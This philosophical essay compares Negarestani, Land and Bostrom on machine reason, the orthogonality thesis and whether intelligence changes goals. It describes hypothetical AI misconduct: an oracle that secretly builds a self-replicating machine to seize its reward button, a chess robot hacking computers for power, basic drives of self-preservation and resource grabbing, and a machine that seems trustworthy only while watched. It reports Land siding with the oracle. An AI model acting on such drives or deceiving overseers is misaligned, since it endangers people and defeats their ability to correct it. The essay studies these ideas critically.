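Negarestani treats "human" as a status that a machine could earn by binding itself to norms. In the 2025 essay, he writes that anyone who recognises a machine as a rational agent takes on duties towards it. They must not dominate it or use it as a tool, because that would be a new form of slavery. People owe no such duties to a machine that cannot bind itself to norms, but it also has no right to rule them. Negarestani thinks that calling it superintelligent would give authority to a mechanism that nobody can cross-examine.

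It may be very hard to tell whether a machine has bound itself. Suppose one promises its users confidentiality and keeps the promise even when breaking it would help with a task. When someone points out a lapse, it admits the fault and acts differently afterwards. This looks like commitment, but a machine trained to seem trustworthy might do the same while anyone was watching. Negarestani offers no test to tell the two apart. The company that owns the machine would also have a motive to set a high standard for what counts as commitment.

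The standard also leaves out people who cannot give reasons, such as newborn babies and some people with severe dementia. Negarestani wrote in 2014 that without the ability to give reasons, "human" is only a biological fact, which does not by itself require any special conduct. He therefore needs another ground for our duties to babies. The ability to suffer is the obvious candidate, but it would also cover many animals, and perhaps machines that could suffer but not reason.

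### Whether reason is only one kind of intelligence

Le's main objection is that Negarestani mistakes one local form of intelligence for all possible forms. Negarestani uses the word "parochialist" for people who confuse local features of the human mind with universal ones. Le makes the same charge against him, arguing that language and community are also local features. He offers Bitcoin as a rival form of intelligence and quotes Land's remark that even if language has real privileges, they do not guarantee it "a durable supremacy".

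He also appeals to connectionism, the theory that complex behaviour can arise from many simple linked units without symbolic rules to direct them. This does not help him much, because Negarestani also rejects the idea that thought is built on explicit rules, and wants to explain reasoning in terms of simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. Negarestani's claim is about what a mind must be able to do, whatever its parts are. People reason with brains that are also made of simple linked units.

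The general charge is harder to answer. Someone who had only seen birds might conclude, after careful thought, that flight requires feathers. Negarestani tries to avoid this kind of mistake by removing every human feature a mind could do without, but he keeps language and community. The Kanzi story cannot show that he was right to keep them, because he built both into it.

Negarestani could reply that his critics have to use reason to attack it. He makes this argument against what he calls the "greedy sceptic", who claims that we know nothing while confidently presenting a theory of why. Le answers that Land denies only that reasoning works best, not that it works. This is a fair answer, because a person can use one method to work out that another is better, just as they can use a slide rule to work out that a computer would be faster.

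By 2025 Negarestani was relying less on a theory of mind and more on a claim about authority. He still writes that intelligence which nobody can make intelligible "is not intelligence". This is not convincing, because most people would reasonably call a machine intelligent if it reliably designed drugs by methods no chemist could follow. His better argument is that whatever claims authority over people must remain open to challenge and correction.

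Suppose a hospital allocates donor livers using a program that predicts survival better than any doctor. Its accuracy is a good reason to consult it, but a patient it passes over may ask why the hospital gives livers to those likely to live longest rather than to the sickest. More accurate predictions would not settle that question. If nobody can raise it or change the program, the hospital has power over her but has not justified using that power.

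Negarestani asks only that people remain able to understand a power well enough to correct it. He does not demand that they understand it completely in advance, or that future minds obey present norms. He compares thinking to designing a ship's steering gear, which does not control the storm. In practice, he wants institutions that have public standards and can review their decisions, withdraw them and repair the damage. This argument would hold even if Le were right that there are other, better kinds of intelligence, because being better at solving problems does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

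### What the 2026 concession leaves of the book

In 2026 Negarestani conceded that AI is not developing as his book had pictured. His concession was prompted by *The Superdark Factory* (2026), a paper on automation by Marek Poliks, Roberto Alonso Trillo, Ty Dunn, Hugh Scott-Douglas and a writer known as Jay. *The Superdark Factory* describes something like a company with no people inside, which decides what to make, how and why, and keeps improving itself. Its designers would want it to produce things they could not have thought to request, so they give up control over its internal organisation. They govern it through the conditions they set at the start and a charter that the factory can partly revise.

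Negarestani replied that October in *A Darkness unto Itself* (TripleAmpersand Journal, 2026). He still holds that *Intelligence and Spirit* gives the right criterion for rational agency, but he no longer thinks AI is likely to develop the way the book says a mind does. He writes that today's systems show that "operational agency can intensify" without the kind of rational integration he associates with sapience. On this view, a machine can get better at acting, and at reorganising itself, without being able to justify what it does.

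This weakens one of Negarestani's arguments as well as his forecast. He had objected that stories about superintelligence take self-improvement for granted, when it requires self-knowledge and therefore language and a community. If a system can reorganise itself without entering the space of reasons, that objection loses most of its force. He can still deny that the machine Land expects would be a rational agent, but he has much less reason to deny that someone could build it. He also can't assume that such a machine would correct its goals by reasoning about them, as the book expects a true AGI to do.

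Language models raise another difficulty for the Kanzi story. They learn from an enormous record of people giving and asking for reasons, and people then correct their answers, which is quite like Kanzi's education. If they still lack sapience, Negarestani has to explain what Kanzi has that they do not. He suggested an answer in 2025, when he wrote that a model projects futures "it cannot want" and does not carry its origins as memory. Kanzi had a memory and goals before it met Sue and Matata. But if memory and goals make the difference, language and community are not enough for general intelligence, even if they are necessary.

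Negarestani's criticism of the factory paper makes his standard easier to meet. The paper argues that because outsiders cannot usefully describe the whole factory, no part inside it could model the whole either. Negarestani replies that an organisation can revise itself with only partial self-knowledge. Nobody in a large firm understands everything, but the accountants can find out that a division is losing money, and the managers can change it. Rational agency requires some ability to reconsider the terms on which one acts, but not complete self-knowledge. This seems to imply that an automated firm could become partly rational even if no single machine in it resembled Kanzi.

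He also warns that people can keep a formal right to decide after they lose the ability to use it. For example, a manager may have to approve every order an automated purchasing system places, but no longer know enough about the business to refuse one.

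## Whether greater intelligence changes what a mind values

Land and Negarestani both expect a mind's values to change as it becomes more intelligent. Land thinks competition will leave only minds that pursue intelligence for its own sake, whereas Negarestani thinks a mind that can reason can also discover that its goals are mistaken. Both views seem to be ruled out by Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, under which a machine could become more intelligent than any human and still keep a goal that any human would find idiotic.

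### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal", picturing them as two axes at right angles on a graph where nearly every point is a possible mind.

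Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might master physics and economics and understand that people don't want it to melt down their cars for wire. It would melt them down anyway, because knowing what people want wouldn't make it want the same thing.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple machine could not hold a complicated goal in its memory, and a clever machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. He also doesn't claim that the paperclip machine would be rational in every sense. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild headache on Monday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner.

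The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It does not imply that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely or equally easy to build. Bostrom does think that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. If paperclip-makers turned out to be very unlikely, the thesis would still be true, but we would have much less reason to worry about them.

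### Land's case against it

Land builds his case on an idea that his opponents accept. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any final goal gives a machine the same few instrumental goals, such as preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving itself, which he called basic drives. Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would try to improve its own algorithms, and it might break into other people's computers to get more processing power. It would usually not want to change its goals, because a robot that stopped caring about chess would play less of it.

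In his post "Against Orthogonality", Land writes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". In the same passage, which Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land adds that nature has never produced a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". He means that every final value grew out of a means to something else. For example, sugar was once a scarce source of energy, and people now eat sweets because they like them.

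Land's argument, put together from his blog posts and his drafts on bitcoin, has four steps:

1. Whatever a mind wants, intelligence will help it to get it.
2. To want an end is to want the means to it, so every mind really wants intelligence.
3. Minds that devote themselves to becoming more intelligent out-compete the rest.
4. Intelligence is therefore the only goal that lasts.

Bostrom can accept the first step, except in odd cases such as the machine that wants to be stupid. It is close to his own view that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. The disagreement begins with the second step.

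### Whether we want whatever we need

Le quotes Land's most concise statement of the second step: "To will the end—whatever the end—is to will the means, automatically." In the post "Will-to-Think", Land applies this to runaway machine intelligence, which he names Pythia after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He argues that whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, so what we really want is Pythia.

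Negarestani replies in Triple Ampersand that he needs oxygen to write, but what he wants is still to write. He thinks Land changes the meaning of "want" during the argument, using it first for a goal, then for anything required to reach that goal, and finally to say that this requirement is what one desired all along.

One way to tell a goal from a means is to ask what someone would do if they could have one without the other. A commuter buys a train ticket every morning, but she would stop if her office moved next door. The paperclip machine would build better and better computers for as long as they helped it make paperclips, but it would melt them down for paperclips if it ran out of other metal.

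Land can reply that means often become ends, as when a man who starts saving for his retirement ends up a miser. That is true, and Land may also be right about how evolution produced human values, but it produced many of them. People love music, friends and adopted children for their own sake, and they use contraception even though evolution selected their ancestors for having offspring. If means can become ends, intelligence is only one of many means that might. People also become misers partly because they can't inspect their own motives very well. A machine that could inspect its motives would have a reason to stop a means from becoming an end, since its present goal would suffer.

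Pollack instead thinks that if Land is right that nobody will find purposes outside nature, Pollack himself would be free to choose his own, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies. Land calls such concerns "monkey business", but Pollack stands by them.

Land's post "Pythia Unbound" shows the difficulty most clearly. It discusses an imaginary oracle, a machine that answers questions and wants only to have its reward button pressed. The oracle gives good answers until people rely on it. Then somebody asks it to cure a rare disease, and it supplies a genetic design for what is secretly a tiny machine under its control. This machine spreads and converts the earth into equipment for pressing and protecting the button. The story was meant as a warning, but Land takes the oracle's side and urges it to ignore the button and cultivate its intelligence instead. Nothing in the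 story gives the oracle a reason to take his advice, since it wants only button presses and would get fewer by ignoring the button.

### Gandhi's pill

Writers on AI safety often use a story about Gandhi to illustrate the wish to keep one's goals. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he is against killing and can see that he would kill people if he took it.

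In "Will-to-Think", Land objects that the Gandhi thought experiment is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do. Land instead imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee, and that only someone who had taken it could think through. He calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think, and asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. If Gandhi refuses the pill, he has to explain why, and to do so he must rely on the intelligence he has declined to increase.

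The dilemma leaves out most of what a sensible person would do. Without refusing to think, Gandhi could ask for a quarter of a pill, look for a slower method that he could stop halfway, wait to see what the pill does to somebody else, or spend a year working out which of his values he would be glad to lose.

Land's question also relies on two meanings of "intelligence", skill at getting what one wants and wisdom about what matters. A brilliant swindler has the skill, but that doesn't make him a good judge of what is right. If the pill improves only that skill, Gandhi has no reason to trust the values he ends up with. He has a good reason to take it if it makes him wiser, but Land would then have to show that an AI improving itself becomes wiser as well as more capable.

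Land is still right to oppose fixing present human values forever, which would be absurd in a similar way to avoiding every book that might change one's mind. The pill dilemma is a good argument against fixing them, but a poor one for accepting whatever values come with greater power.

### Whether competition leaves only one goal

In the third step of his argument, Land also tells people who refuse the pill that they will lose. This step does not depend on what anybody really wants.

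In an invented example, two machines each start with a capability of 1. One puts all its effort into improving itself and grows by 10% per period. The other spends part of its effort making paperclips and grows by 7%. After 50 periods, the first has reached about 117 and the second about 29, so the first has 80% of their combined capability. After 100 periods, it has about 94%. The paperclip-maker has also grown enormously, so it need not disappear, but it will probably struggle if the two compete for the same energy and materials.

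Suppose the second machine is patient and works out that it can eventually make far more paperclips if it makes none at first. It puts everything into improving itself, so it also grows by 10% each period. After 50 periods both machines have reached 117. Competition cannot favor either one, because they behave in the same way and differ only in what they plan to do later. Land therefore needs to show that a final goal other than intelligence slows a machine down even while it is not acting on that goal.

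For Land's argument to hold, the patient machine's goal would have to keep slowing its growth, though even a tiny reduction would be enough if the competition lasted long enough. If the machine lost a tenth of its capability once and then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep about 47% of their combined capability forever. But if its goal reduced its growth from 10% to 9.9% per period, its share would fall to about 29% after 1,000 periods and to about 1% after 5,000.

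In 2026, defenders of Land tried to show that a fixed goal such as making paperclips would put a superintelligence at a disadvantage. They conceded that a superintelligent paperclip-maker is possible and that the winners of the competition need not be kind to humans. But they argued that a goal depends on a picture of the world. "Paperclip" is a human word for a piece of bent wire of a certain size. A machine that keeps revising its physics has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip in its new terms and make sure that its copies and successors agree. They argued that a machine that values intelligence itself doesn't have to preserve this human category, so it will gradually pull ahead.

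Bostrom accepts that goals can use up resources in roughly this way. He writes that an agent may discard part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than its likely importance justifies. But this would remove rarely used details, and it is hard to see why a paperclip-maker would discard its goal of making paperclips. It could also store a careful description of paperclips and put off the translation until it was ready to start production.

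A better reply is that "intelligence" needs translating too, because a machine that wants to become more intelligent must decide what counts as more intelligent, and its answer may change with its theories. It must check that its successors haven't drifted into pursuing something else, such as high scores on its own tests. The paperclip-maker also has an advantage, because it will stop improving itself when this no longer helps it make paperclips. Intelligence isn't necessary for success, as bacteria show, and a machine that values it for its own sake might keep using energy to gain more of it even when this brings no further power.

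The race might also end early if one machine gained control of all the others while pursuing its goal still put it at only a small disadvantage. No competitor would then be left to exploit its inefficiency. Land's defenders answer that this ruler would always have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. That shows it would go on needing intelligence, but not that it would come to want intelligence for its own sake, just as needing oxygen doesn't make people want oxygen for its own sake.

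Selection can still favour some goals over others. Training an AI on many different tasks, for example, might favour a general habit of seeking reward over goals that help with only one task. But such an AI would be more like the oracle with its button than like Land's Pythia. Land has a reasonable case that some goals will be much more common than others among powerful machines, but not that there will be only one. Even if only one survived, Negarestani would say that outcompeting the others had not justified it.

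### A position in between

Land pictures his view as a diagonal. bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, a set of notes on his seminar, says he challenges the orthogonality thesis with a "diagonal method" drawn from the mathematician Georg Cantor and from Kant. On Bostrom's graph, a diagonal would mean that the cleverer a mind becomes, the more it cares about becoming cleverer.

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the obliqueness thesis, which holds that values are neither independent of intelligence nor fixed by it. The name refers to a slanted line that is neither orthogonal nor diagonal.

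She doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs that change as it learns and values that don't. A rabbit cannot prefer one arrangement of computers around a star to another, because it can't think of either. It would need new concepts to form a preference, and it couldn't simply derive that preference from its liking for clover. Much of what people call human values may be like this. We can't work out what to do with a galaxy from our views about family life until we have thought a good deal more about both.

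Taylor also argues from consistency. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. A trader could charge him a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until he had no money left. Avoiding every trap of this kind takes a great deal of computation, so more intelligent minds will tend to have more consistent preferences. To that extent, goals depend on intelligence. But consistency doesn't determine what a mind values, since a mind that prefers paperclips to stamps can be just as consistent as one with the opposite preference.

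Taylor thinks a friendly AI and a paperclip-maker would do much the same things for a long time. Both would gather energy, build computers and send probes to other stars, and they might differ visibly only after millions of years. This helps explain why Land finds the basic drives so impressive, since they might be all an observer could see. Either machine would still endanger anyone living on the planet it converted into computers.

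Bostrom could accept most of this, since he already says that simple minds cannot have complex goals. Taylor mainly objects to the idea that intelligence and goals vary independently. She seems right that learning changes goals, but Bostrom's practical worry remains, because goals can change a great deal without becoming kinder.

### Whether reason corrects a machine's goals

In a passage from *Intelligence and Spirit* that Le quotes, Negarestani argues, without relying on competition, that if machines can use concepts, draw practical inferences and act autonomously, their ideals will "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason".

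A paperclip-maker of this kind might announce that it ought to turn a hospital into paperclips. If a doctor asked why, a machine that understood the word "ought" would know that the question was fair. It might answer that paperclips are useful, and the doctor could reply that they are of no use to dead people. The machine would then have to find a better reason or change its plan. Bostrom's paperclip-maker would never have this conversation, except perhaps to trick the doctor, because it makes paperclips without claiming that they are useful or that it ought to make them.

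The three philosophers therefore disagree partly because they mean different things by intelligence:

| | Bostrom | Land | Negarestani |
|---|---|---|---|
| What intelligence is | Skill at prediction and planning | Self-reinforcing optimisation | Reasoning that is open to criticism |
| Could a highly intelligent machine live for paperclips? | Yes | Not for long | Only if its goal stayed open to correction |
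| What would change its goal | Perhaps nothing | Competition and self-improvement | Reasons |

Le nevertheless puts Negarestani on Bostrom's side, claiming that both separate facts from values and therefore treat norms as orthogonal to intelligence. He is right that Negarestani separates facts from values. For Negarestani, no fact about nature, including the eventual extinction of all life, settles what anyone ought to think or do.

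But Le conflates two claims, that facts do not settle values and that intelligence does not settle goals. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, which is the orthogonality thesis. Kant did not derive morality from facts about nature, yet he thought that reason makes moral demands on every rational being. Negarestani is closer to Kant here than to David Hume, who thought reason could only serve desires it had not chosen. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares Bostrom's thesis with Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, though it notes that Bostrom's is narrower. Bostrom says that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong about motivation.

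Le also argues that Negarestani's reasoners are less free than they suppose, because any norm they choose commits them to maximising intelligence in order to follow it. This repeats Land's second step and is overstated. Someone who has promised to water a neighbour's plants needs some intelligence to keep the promise, but more would make very little difference.

A harder question for Negarestani is where correction would lead. A mind can be open to correction without being corrected. The paperclip-maker might also stop claiming that paperclips are useful and say that it simply likes them. The doctor could still object that liking paperclips does not entitle the machine to demolish a hospital. Negarestani would agree, because he thinks reasoners owe one another recognition and must not dominate each other. But the machine has to accept that the doctor's objection counts for this to change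 what it does. Slaveholders discussed justice with one another, sometimes with great subtlety, while ignoring the people they enslaved. Their arguments were open to correction throughout, but correcting them took centuries.

Even a machine that listened to everybody might reach conclusions that humans would hate. It might decide that people have no right to eat animals, or that a billion new minds have a better claim to the earth's energy than humans do, and it might be right. Negarestani could not consistently object, since he says that reason may revise any portrait of the human, including our own. His argument gives some reason to hope that a reasoning machine would explain itself and listen to replies, but much less reason to expect that humans would like the outcome.

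The argument does not apply to a powerful optimiser that lacks sapience. Negarestani has conceded that machines can become better at acting without becoming able to justify what they do, and such a machine may have no ideals for reason to correct. He can deny that it is intelligent in his sense, just as Parfit can deny that the man who chooses agony on Tuesday is rational. But Bostrom worries about what the machine could do, whatever we call it. If it could plan well enough to take the hospital apart, the doctor would need a way to stop it that did not depend on persuading it.
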